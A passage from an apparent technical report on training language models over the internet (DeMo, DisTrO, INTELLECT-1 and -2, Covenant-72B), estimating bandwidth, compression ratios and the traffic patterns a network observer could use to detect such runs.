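Take two parameters whose gradients are 1.0 and 0.3 at every step, and a site that may send only one value per step:

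| Step | Remainder plus new gradient | Sent | Kept for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.3) | 1.0 for the first | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.0 for the first | (0, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.9) | 1.0 for the first | (0, 0.9) |
| 4 | (1.0, 1.2) | 1.2 for the second | (1.0, 0) |
| 5 | (2.0, 0.3) | 2.0 for the first | (0, 0.3) |

After five steps, the site has sent everything for the first parameter and 1.2 of the 1.5 for the second. Without the stored remainder, the second parameter would never have moved.

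Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, compared several kinds of compression with error feedback on a 512-million-parameter model, using a variant of DiLoCo without outer momentum. Cutting values to two bits did not change the loss, sending a random 6.25 percent of the values raised it slightly, and sending only the largest values lowered it. Their explanation is that the stored remainder carries over information from earlier rounds, much as momentum does.

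### DeMo step by step

DeMo uses the momentum itself as the store. Each site keeps its own running total of gradients and sends only the strongest parts of it. One training step goes as follows:

1. Each site computes its gradient G and adds it to its own momentum, M ← βM + G, usually with β = 0.999. The sites do not average their gradients, so their momenta differ.
2. The site cuts M into blocks of 64 by 64 values and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images. It turns the 4,096 values of a block into the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns, from smooth to fine. Four equal values (3, 3, 3, 3), for example, become (6, 0, 0, 0).
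3. In each block, the site selects the k strongest components, for instance k = 8.
4. It subtracts all or part of the selected components from M and keeps the rest for later steps.
5. The sites exchange their selected components, average them and reverse the transform.
6. Every site moves each weight by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the result.

All sites apply the same update, so the weights stay the same everywhere and only the momenta diverge. DeMo uses the momentum to store error feedback, so error feedback needs no extra memory. DeMo also keeps one statistic per parameter instead of the two that AdamW keeps, which saves 280 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters at 32 bits per value.

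With the transform, eight components can change all 4,096 weights in a block instead of only eight, because each wave pattern extends over the whole block. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the cosine transform clearly beat no transform, and a random rotation did slightly better still but took more computation. As Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains, JPEG always compresses the fine patterns most, whereas DeMo picks the strongest components, whether fine or coarse, so that no part of the momentum is permanently at a disadvantage.

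The subtraction in step 4 is essential because without it, a site selects nearly the same components again and again. Subtracting only a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

The method relies on real momentum being concentrated in a few components, which is not guaranteed. If all 4,096 components in a block were equally strong, any eight would carry only 0.2 percent of the block's total energy (the sum of the components' squares).

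### DisTrO's 857-fold saving and DeMo's results

Nous Research announced DisTrO in August 2024, before it had published an algorithm. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (2024), Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 H100s. The final loss was 2.373, compared with 2.449 for AdamW with all-reduce and the same settings. Each chip received 86.8 MB per step with DisTrO, 857 times less than the 74.4 GB it received without it. The DisTrO run took 19.8 hours, and the AdamW run took 17.1.

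The 74.4 GB is much more than an efficient cluster would need. A 16-bit gradient for this model is 2.4 GB, and 74.4 GB is 31 times that, so each chip in the baseline receives the whole gradient from each of the 31 others. With a ring, each chip would receive about 4.7 GB, and DisTrO would reduce that by a factor of about 54. The figure of 857 is correct for the size of a single update, which fell from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB.

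The report's abstract claims savings of "four to five orders of magnitude", more than the 857-fold reduction in its own experiment. The report also mentions preliminary tests with reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and 10,000 times in fine-tuning, but gives no data for them. The project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO* page, later lowered the claim to three to four orders of magnitude. It also calls DeMo the original idea behind DisTrO. The DeMo paper, from late 2024, therefore explains the principle, but its algorithm may not be the one that produced the 857-fold result.

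The DeMo paper reports smaller savings in its own experiments. Its models, with 300 million and about one billion parameters, were each trained on 100 billion tokens. With k = 8, each chip training the larger model sent 27.6 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB. The model scored 47 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible ending to a short passage, against 43 percent with AdamW. Sending eight components out of 4,096 reduced the data 88-fold rather than 512-fold because each component takes up about 12 bytes with its position. Tighter packing could recover much of the difference.

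These comparisons used standard learning rates for AdamW. In shorter runs at 300 million parameters, Peng and colleagues tuned both optimizers much more thoroughly, and AdamW then did better than DeMo after the same number of steps. They still conclude that DeMo causes no noticeable slowdown. A fairer reading is that DeMo greatly reduces communication but modestly lowers quality.

### Tests by other groups

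Researchers outside Nous have tested DeMo only on small models. *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to models too large for one chip and trained the small language model T5-Small on two machines with two chips each. AdamW had the lowest validation loss, and the loss with DeMo's compression was only slightly higher. On a 100-megabit connection, a step took 0.96 seconds when the machines sent one component per block, compared with 11.35 seconds for AdamW. With the milder compression of 32 components per block, a step took 21.3 seconds, which was slower than AdamW with no compression.

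The tests disagree about whether DeMo or DiLoCo is better. Peng and colleagues found that with eight workers and similar compression, DeMo reached a lower perplexity. Sarfi and colleagues, whose own method SparseLoCo competes with both, found the opposite at 512 million parameters with eight replicas:

| Method | Final loss | Size of one update | Number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 |
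| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of components | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 |
| DeMo, 3.12% of components | 2.86 | 40 MB | 2,445 |

Over the whole run, the first DeMo version sent 24 GB of updates per replica, compared with 84 GB for DiLoCo, so DeMo's higher loss came with less traffic. The second version sent 98 GB and still did worse than DiLoCo. Sending more components raised the loss here but generally helped in Peng and colleagues' experiments, so the settings may not have suited DeMo. Neither group is neutral, and it is not yet clear which method is better.

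### Training runs on Psyche

Nous Research itself has carried out the largest runs with these methods. In December 2024 it tested DisTrO on a 15-billion-parameter model for 11,000 steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It then built Psyche, a network that lets computers in different places join a training run and uses a blockchain to keep track of them. Psyche's software extends DeMo by having computers start the next step while they are still sharing the results of the last one. It also lets them send only the sign of each selected component, which shrinks updates by a further factor of more than three.

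Psyche's first big project was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, but the run did not get that far. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts Consilience among the largest decentralized runs, none of which used more than about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Consilience was trained on at most about 2.5 trillion tokens, an eighth of the plan. The last Consilience checkpoint on the Psyche Foundation's model list dates from August 2025, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move "from provability to performance". Smaller runs in late 2025 used 4-billion-parameter models to test different mixtures of training data.

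Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how 24 Psyche nodes also fine-tuned a finished 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, processing 144,000 tokens per second. Communication took no longer than computation, so the chips did not have to wait for it. Nous trained a second version conventionally, with AdamW, and the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison at a useful scale, but fine-tuning needs far less computation than training from scratch, and Nous gave no figures for network traffic.

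### What compression does to the running example

If DisTrO's ratio of 857 held for the running example's 140 GB gradient, one update would be 163 MB. Each site would send it to the seven others, or 1.14 GB per ten-second step.

| Method | Each site sends per step | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 245 GB | 196 Gbps |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 11.1 GB | 8.9 Gbps |
| DeMo, k = 8, signs only | 3.7 GB | 3.0 Gbps |
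| DisTrO, as reported | 1.14 GB | 0.91 Gbps |

For comparison, DiLoCo with H = 100 averaged 1.96 Gbps and Streaming DiLoCo averaged 0.49 Gbps. The figures for DeMo and DisTrO are extrapolations from models with about a billion parameters. Nous Research expects updates to grow more slowly than the model, which would make actual traffic lower than these figures. But in the DeMo experiments, traffic at a given k grew almost in proportion to model size.

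The saving also shrinks as sites join. A ring sends 2(M − 1)/M times the gradient however many sites there are, while compressed updates go separately to each of the M − 1 other sites. If compression makes one update c times smaller, the traffic falls by a factor of

2c / M.

With DisTrO's c = 857, the reduction in traffic is 214-fold for eight sites and 54-fold for 32. With DeMo's c = 88, it is 22-fold for eight sites, and there is no reduction at 176. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which combines DeMo's compression with DiLoCo, reports a similar decline on a small language model. Compression cut DiLoCo's traffic 14-fold with two workers but only 8-fold with four. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo for a small number of data centers, each training internally in the ordinary way.

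A central server would limit the growth in each site's traffic. In one version of DeMo, each site uploads its selected components once and downloads only the direction in which each weight should move, at one bit per weight. In the running example, each site would upload 1.6 GB and download 8.75 GB, regardless of the number of sites.

### A quieter signal with the same beat

DisTrO would cut the traffic in the running example by more than 99 percent. A counter that reports once a minute would show a steady 0.91 Gbps, which, like Streaming DiLoCo's traffic, could be mistaken for ordinary copying. But the traffic would still have the timing of a training run. On 10 Gbps lines, all eight sites would send at the same time for about 0.9 seconds, then send nothing for nine. Every update would also be almost exactly the same size, because k is fixed. Psyche can encrypt all its connections, but encryption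 doesn't hide the timing or size of the updates.

The regular bursts of traffic can be harder to see if the line is slower or if a site computes while it transfers data. On a 1 Gbps line, the same exchange takes 9.1 seconds out of every ten, so a site that keeps computing during the transfer would send data almost continuously. Routing the exchange through a central server would also remove the balance between incoming and outgoing data that marks an ordinary gradient exchange. Psyche's runs also have a second, slower traffic pattern, because they pause at intervals, for example every 500 steps, so that new participants can download the current model. With ten-second steps, a pause would come about every 83 minutes, and each new participant would receive a one-way transfer of 140 GB.

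An observer can also look at which machines exchange data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that the volume of data and the addresses at the other end might expose a run split across several cloud providers. Each provider sees only its own part of the exchange, so they would have to share their records to recognize a common timing pattern.

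## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: training over the public internet

After its OpenDiLoCo experiments, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model about nine times as large. In announcing the run, the company cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's observation that nobody had yet efficiently trained a 10-billion-parameter model across machines scattered around the world. The run lasted from October 10 to November 22, 2024, and covered a trillion tokens. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to work out what an observer of one network link would have recorded.

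### How INTELLECT-1 ran

Thirty companies and individuals contributed machines with eight H100 chips each. Each machine could hold a full replica, so each was its own site. The run started with four machines and peaked at 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. The connections between them ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, on the order of a thousandth of the bandwidth between machines in a conventional training cluster.

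The machines used DiLoCo with H = 100, and the 100 steps between synchronizations took 38 minutes. They then combined their outer gradients in a ring all-reduce with 8 bits per value. For each block of weights, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal intervals and sent only the number of each value's interval. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the receiving machine did the addition at 32-bit precision.

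Jaghouar and colleagues put the total reduction in data sent at a factor of 400, with a factor of 100 from less frequent exchanges and a factor of four from sending 8 bits instead of 32. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in the running example, the reduction is a factor of 200.

The time an exchange took depended on how far apart the machines were. The last column gives the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into training the model.

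| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Compute utilization | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges (baseline) | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Long-distance exchanges were also erratic. The median global exchange took just under eight minutes, but the average was about ten because some took up to twice the median. In a ring, every machine waits for the slowest link, and fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between machines and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. All traffic ran through an encrypted virtual private network, which also slowed transfers between continents.

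New machines joined every few days. Each one downloaded the model and the optimizer's statistics from a machine already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the other machines paused until it finished. Jaghouar and colleagues had tried continuing training on the other machines during the download, but the new machine's loss then jumped slightly in its first steps.

Each machine also sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. If a machine failed during an exchange, the rest tried again without it. The run handled the loss of single machines well, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, training suffered and the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

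### One hour on one site's link

At 8 bits per value, the outer gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model is 10 GB. By the ring formula, each of 14 machines sends 2 × 13/14 × 10 = 18.6 GB per exchange and receives the same amount. With machines on three continents, an hour that begins just after an exchange would look like this:

| Minutes | What the machines do | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|---|
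| 0–38 | Train separately | Heartbeats and bandwidth tests |
| 38–46 | Exchange outer gradients | 18.6 GB at about 320 Mbps |
| 46–60 | Train separately | Heartbeats and bandwidth tests |

The next exchange would begin at minute 84. If all the machines were in the United States, transferring the same 18.6 GB would take 103 seconds at about 1.4 Gbps. The global run needed an average of 54 Mbps in each direction over a whole cycle, which many household fiber connections can carry. Ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit gradients would have needed about 13 Gbps for the same model at the same speed.

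A once-a-minute counter would show these bursts, as with DiLoCo in the running example, and they began at all sites together. The bursts varied a lot in length, but the quiet period between them was 38 minutes wherever the machines were, because every machine had the same chips and the same amount of work. Each site sent about as much data as it received, but an observer would have to add up the site's connections to notice, since a machine in a ring sends to one neighbor and receives from another.

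A new machine joining the run would also leave a trace in the network traffic. The bursts would stop at every site for up to an hour while another machine sent it at least 120 GB, the size of the weights and the two statistics AdamW keeps for each weight, at 32 bits per value.

### Was INTELLECT-1 efficient?

The utilization figures of 83 to 96 percent compare the run with the same machines working without communication. They measure the time lost to communication but not how much the model learned from each token, which can be less under DiLoCo than under data parallelism. To measure the full loss in efficiency, Prime Intellect would have had to train the same model on the same data in a single cluster, and the technical report contains no such run.

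The figures also cover only the regular cycle of training and exchanging. Step 74,700 came about 80 percent of the way through, so the whole run took roughly 93,000 steps. At 46 minutes per 100 steps, the run would have taken 30 days, but it lasted 42. Pauses for new participants, failures and restarts presumably account for much of the difference.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, discusses INTELLECT-1 alongside Meta's Llama 3. Training used 36 to 41 percent of the chips' peak speed for INTELLECT-1 and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3. The comparison favors INTELLECT-1, because its model was small enough for each replica to fit on one machine, while Meta had to spread each replica of a far larger model over many machines, which lowers efficiency.

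Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with older open models trained on conventional clusters. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent, between LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9), which were also trained on a trillion tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 72.3 percent, below both. These scores show that the method can produce a working model of this size, but they can't isolate the effect of distributed training because the training texts also differed. The best evidence of that effect is still OpenDiLoCo's 1.0 percent higher loss with four replicas and H = 125, and a similar penalty for INTELLECT-1 would not be surprising.

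### INTELLECT-2: weights go out, text comes back

INTELLECT-2 (2025) used the internet differently. Prime Intellect took a finished 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and improved it with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts problems, software scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. As NVIDIA (2026) notes, this process depends on inference, because training requires a constant supply of new answers from the model.

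Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. A central training cluster sends the current weights to relay servers, from which volunteers' machines, the samplers, download them.
2. Each sampler picks problems from a set of 285,000 math and coding tasks and generates 16 answers to each. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty for missing the requested length.
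3. The samplers upload their answers as files. Separate machines check that the answers come from the right model, using compact fingerprints of the computation that the samplers attach.
4. The training cluster collects 4,096 answers to 256 problems. For each problem, it makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
5. After eight optimizer steps on these answers, it publishes new weights.

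If all 16 answers to a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The samplers therefore keep generating answers until they have enough groups with differing scores, which adds to the amount of inference.

The 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average to reach all the samplers, a rate of about 590 Mbps. After the download, it took 22 minutes to get enough checked answers for the next batch in a run with shorter answers, and 29 minutes in the main run. The training cluster took 21 to 22 minutes to process a batch.

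These stages overlapped to reduce idle time, and the samplers worked with weights that were at least two rounds old. In preliminary tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did not visibly harm training.

The gains were small. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already gone through. The run is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning over the internet is practical than that it is worth doing on a model that has already had so much of it.

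### Why most of this resembles inference

The samplers, which were volunteers' machines, did inference using vLLM, a standard program for serving models to users. They computed no gradients and exchanged nothing with one another. All the gradient traffic stayed inside the training cluster. The samplers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainers, so an observer looking for gradient exchanges would have found less than a fifth of the run's computation.

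The samplers also downloaded far more data than they uploaded. If the answers in the main run had the requested lengths, they averaged 6,000 tokens, so 4,096 of them would come to about 100 MB at four bytes per token. Discarded answers and fingerprints would add to this, but a single sampler would still have downloaded far more in each cycle than all the samplers together sent back.

An observer could have told an INTELLECT-2 sampler from an ordinary inference server, mainly by its repeated downloads. A server that offers a model to the public has to download the weights first, but may then keep the same version for weeks. An INTELLECT-2 sampler fetched another 62 GB about every half hour. It also received no stream of prompts, unlike the chat service described earlier, because it used a formula to pick problems from a fixed dataset.

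### Sending only the weights that changed

Since then, developers have found ways to shrink these downloads. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why this is possible. Samplers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a typical weight of 0.019, that is 0.000074. One reinforcement learning update might move the weight by only 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 25 updates in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up. In any single update, about 99 percent of the samplers' weights stay exactly the same.

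The trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The samplers insert the new values into their old copy and get exactly the new model, whereas DeMo's compression leaves part of every update for later.

Hugging Face reduced the size of an update for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. It also trained a model to play the word game Wordle, running the trainer, the sampler and the game on three machines that shared no network. The weights passed through an online storage service, and the sampler paused generation for only about a second per update.

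By default, however, Hugging Face's software sends a full copy of the model at every tenth update to give new samplers a starting point. The average over one full copy and nine small updates is about 145 MB per update, so total traffic falls about eightfold instead of fortyfold, unless the storage service avoids sending repeated data. An observer would see mostly small files and, at regular intervals, one as large as the model.

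In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Mihai and Belilovsky (2026) sent about 1 percent of the usual data for a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the method on a live decentralized network. With 50-second steps, the method needed a 0.2 Gbps link instead of a 20 Gbps link to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time.

Companies that host models for others use the same idea. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* presents it as a way to use spare chips in several regions and clouds. Baseten compares the old and new weight files bit by bit, which produces a file of almost all zeros, and compresses it. The table combines these results with the figures that Hugging Face quotes from Fireworks AI.

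| Source | Model | Full weights | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB |
| Mihai and Belilovsky | 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 140 MB |
| Fireworks AI | 1 trillion parameters | 1,100 GB | 22 GB |
| Baseten | GLM-5.3 | 769 GB | 1.7 GB |

Baseten's reduction of more than 450 times is unusually large. Only 0.09 percent of the values in its test files differed, about a tenth of the usual share, so other runs may not match it. Reductions of 30 to 100 times are more typical. *Delta Weight Sync*, from the documentation of the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, gives the remaining traffic as 1 to 3 percent. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of about 100 times, also without any loss.

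An operator can send even less data by leaving the model unchanged and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes sending adapters as small as a few megabytes between machines.

Commercial developers already train this way. Hugging Face says that the coding-tool company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model with the trainer and the samplers in different regions, uploading compressed changes to shared storage after every training step.

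The method depends on reinforcement learning updates being very small. INTELLECT-1's learning rate was 0.000075, about 25 times the one in Hugging Face's example, and its machines took 100 steps between exchanges. Most of the stored weights would have changed in that time, so sending only the changed weights would have saved little.

INTELLECT-2, on the other hand, would have been a good candidate. Its learning rate was 0.0000003, so the eight steps in each cycle could move a weight by about 0.0000024 in total, slightly less than one step in Hugging Face's example. If 1 percent of the data had been enough, each download would have been about 0.6 GB and taken eight seconds instead of 14 minutes.

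### Volume, direction and timing

The table compares the external network traffic of one INTELLECT-1 site and one INTELLECT-2 sampler, assuming the sampler fetched new weights once per batch of answers.

| | Received per cycle | Sent per cycle | Length of cycle | Average rate received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, three continents | 18.6 GB | 18.6 GB | 46 min | 54 Mbps |
| INTELLECT-2 sampler | 62 GB | Part of about 100 MB | 22–29 min | 290–380 Mbps |
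| The same sampler, changes only | 0.6 GB | Part of about 100 MB | 22–29 min | 3–4 Mbps |

An INTELLECT-2 sampler received several times as much data as an INTELLECT-1 site, partly because its model was three times as large and its weights used 16 bits per value. If it had received only the changes to the weights, it would have needed less network capacity than a typical video stream.

INTELLECT-2's timing was also looser. INTELLECT-1's machines had to exchange data at the same time, because none could continue without the average. INTELLECT-2's samplers received new weights at different times, depending on their connections, and started generating as soon as the weights arrived.

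Later methods allow much longer delays. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on answers generated with weights 64 updates old. To correct for the delay, the trainer scales each token's contribution to the update by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older one was. A sampler that can use such old weights does not have to download every version, or download at a set time. In Baseten's design, each group of samplers checks for new versions and downloads them independently. An observer of one sampler's link may then see neither a large volume of traffic nor a regular pattern.

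An observer can learn more where the samplers' traffic comes together. INTELLECT-2 distributed all its weights through a small set of relay servers, and Hugging Face's samplers all read from the same storage folder. Someone with access to such a service's records would see many distant machines fetching the same series of files. The samplers also have to send their answers back to the trainer. A conference talk published by AI Engineer describes groups of samplers in different places that receive only the changes to a 500 GB model and return their answers to a central trainer. INTELLECT-2's trainer was still a conventional cluster, so an observer inside it would have seen the usual gradient exchange at every optimizer step.

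## Covenant-72B: fewer and smaller exchanges combined

DiLoCo reduces traffic by exchanging updates rarely, and DeMo by making each update small. SparseLoCo, the method used to train the 72.7-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, does both. Sarfi and colleagues had earlier tested it against DiLoCo and DeMo on small models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI trained the model from scratch over the internet, on a network open to anyone with suitable hardware.

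### Why leftovers can replace momentum

Sarfi and colleagues tried the obvious way to combine the two savings, which is to run DiLoCo and send only the largest values of each outer gradient. With or without error feedback, the loss rose steeply once they left out most of the values. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps pushing the weights in the direction of the few large values it receives, which then outweigh the rest.

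SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback alone. In a test on a 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. Sarfi and colleagues then gave each replica its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every round, much as error feedback removes whatever a site has just sent. This version reached a loss of 2.761, so the leftover entries can provide nearly all the benefit of outer momentum.

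In the comparison where DiLoCo did better than DeMo, SparseLoCo sent about 3 percent of the values and reached a loss of 2.70, only 0.01 higher than data parallelism. Each replica sent 2.8 GB of updates over the whole run, a thirtieth of DiLoCo's total.

### One round of Covenant-72B

Each participant in the Covenant run had at least one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which held a full replica. A round went as follows:

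1. All participants start with the same weights and take H = 30 AdamW steps within a fixed window of 20 minutes. Each participant processes about 11.8 million tokens in that time.
2. The software computes the outer gradient Δ and adds it to 95 percent of the stored remainder e.
3. It cuts the result into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes two bits.
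4. It stores whatever it is not sending: e ← 0.95e + Δ − (values sent).
5. The participant uploads the compressed update to its own folder in a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare.
6. A validator program selects up to 20 updates. Every participant downloads them, averages them and subtracts the average from the shared weights.

The factor of 0.95 shrinks leftover values each round. One that is never sent loses half its weight in about 14 rounds, so some information is permanently lost.

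### Where the factor of 146 comes from

A block of 4,096 values takes up 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. SparseLoCo sends 64 of them, with two bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146.

Sending only one of every 64 values shrinks each exchange by a factor of 64, and using 14 bits per value instead of 32 shrinks it by a further factor of 2.3.

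The positions make up six-sevenths of the message. In theory 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the compression factor to about 219. Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this limit slowed the software too much, but Sarfi and colleagues describe a code that comes within 0.6 bits of it at similar settings, with negligible delay. Later runs could therefore send updates almost a third smaller. Cutting the values from two bits to one would save less, and in Sarfi and colleagues' tests it raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79.

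Synchronizing every 30 steps raises the saving to a factor of about 4,400 relative to sending a 32-bit gradient at every step, or about 2,200 relative to the 16-bit gradients in the running example. These factors don't measure a participant's total traffic, because each participant also has to download every other participant's update. Compared with a 16-bit ring all-reduce at every step, a participant in a group of 20 sends about 4,200 times less data but receives only about 220 times less.

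### What one participant sends and receives

At 896 bits per block, an update for the whole model is 2.0 GB. With 20 contributors, each participant downloads 19 updates, or 37.8 GB. Lidin and colleagues report that the communication phase took 70 seconds on average, so a full cycle takes 1,270 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

| | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Data per round | 2.0 GB | 37.8 GB |
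| Average rate over the cycle | 12.5 Mbps | 238 Mbps |
| Rate needed to finish in 70 seconds | 227 Mbps | 4.3 Gbps |
| Link limits given in the paper | 110 Mbps | 500 Mbps |

The last two rows contradict each other. At 500 Mbps the downloads alone would take ten minutes, so the chips would be computing at most 66 percent of the time, but Lidin and colleagues report 94.5 percent. The limits are most likely in megabytes per second, not megabits. At 500 megabytes per second the downloads would take 76 seconds, or 63 with the average number of contributors. The timing that Lidin and colleagues give for an earlier 8-billion-parameter run also fits megabytes much better, if the compression was the same. If the limits are in megabytes, participants needed connections of around 4 Gbps, which are easy to get in a data center but rare at home.

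The average rates matter more for a slower line. A 500 Mbps connection could carry the 238 Mbps average if participants kept training during the transfer, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues combined the two methods on a one-billion-parameter model split into three parts. The largest exchange shrank to a third of its size and the loss stayed the same, but they did not test longer delays.

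Ordinary data parallelism at the same speed would have needed about 55 Gbps in each direction. In the running example, with eight sites and ten-second steps, each site using SparseLoCo at Covenant's settings would on average send 51 Mbps and receive 357 Mbps, instead of 196 Gbps in each direction.

An observer of one link would have seen what looked like a machine fetching files from a cloud storage service. The machine received about 19 times as much data as it sent, so its traffic lacked the balance between directions that marks a gradient exchange. Participants also did not need to connect to one another. However, traffic rose at all participants together about every 21 minutes, and the files were all nearly the same size because the software always keeps 64 values per block. Cloudflare could in principle have seen the whole pattern. The run also used a public blockchain, Bittensor, to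 coordinate participants and post the location of their folders, which an operator trying to hide a run would be unlikely to do.

### Who took part, and how hard the chips worked

Templar, the project behind the run, launched it on September 12, 2025, with a goal of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. The run ended after about 6,190 rounds and 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them.

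The validator had to guard against participants who copied others' work or sent junk to collect the rewards the network paid for useful updates. It measured how much an update lowered the loss on a small sample of text. A participant got a negative score if their update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them. The software also rescaled each update so that none could dominate the average. When fewer participants turned up than the schedule assumed, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to extend training.

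In practice, few people could join. A machine with eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to *Orion-100B*, Cruz's account of a rival project. At that price, running 20 machines for the 91 days that 6,190 rounds take would cost about $2.2 million, which is very little for a model of this size.

The 94.5 percent utilization is also a poor measure of how hard the chips worked. At six operations per parameter per token, each eight-chip machine performed about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during the 20-minute window. That is roughly a quarter of the peak speed of eight B200s on ordinary 16-bit calculations, whereas INTELLECT-1 reached 36 to 41 percent on older chips. Because the window had a fixed length, machines that finished early may have spent part of it waiting.

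### How good the model is

Sarfi and colleagues' small experiments suggest that Covenant's settings reduce quality somewhat. At 512 million parameters with 16 replicas, sending one value in 64 gave a loss 2.6 percent above that of data parallelism at H = 15 and 8.6 percent above it at H = 50. Covenant, with H = 30 and up to 20 replicas, falls between the two. Sending more values lowered the loss at longer intervals, and the penalty seems smaller for larger models. With two billion parameters, H = 50 and four times as many values sent, the loss was about 0.9 percent above that of data parallelism.

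No one has trained a 72-billion-parameter model both ways to measure the penalty at full scale. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in conventional clusters, the LLM360 project's 65-billion-parameter K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The table gives scores on three of their seven tests. The prompts contained no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those in its own report. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The operation counts again assume six operations per parameter per token.

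| Model | Tokens | Operations | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (internet) | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 (cluster) | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B (cluster) | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

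Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two, with less computation than either. On MMLU, it was behind both cluster-trained models until the last 14 billion tokens of training, a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and math, raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1 and put it ahead. Developers have also learned to prepare much better training text since Llama 2 came out in 2023, which could hide a loss of quality from SparseLoCo. The results rule out a severe loss, but not one of the size that the small experiments suggest. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

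### Has anyone trained a larger model over the internet since?

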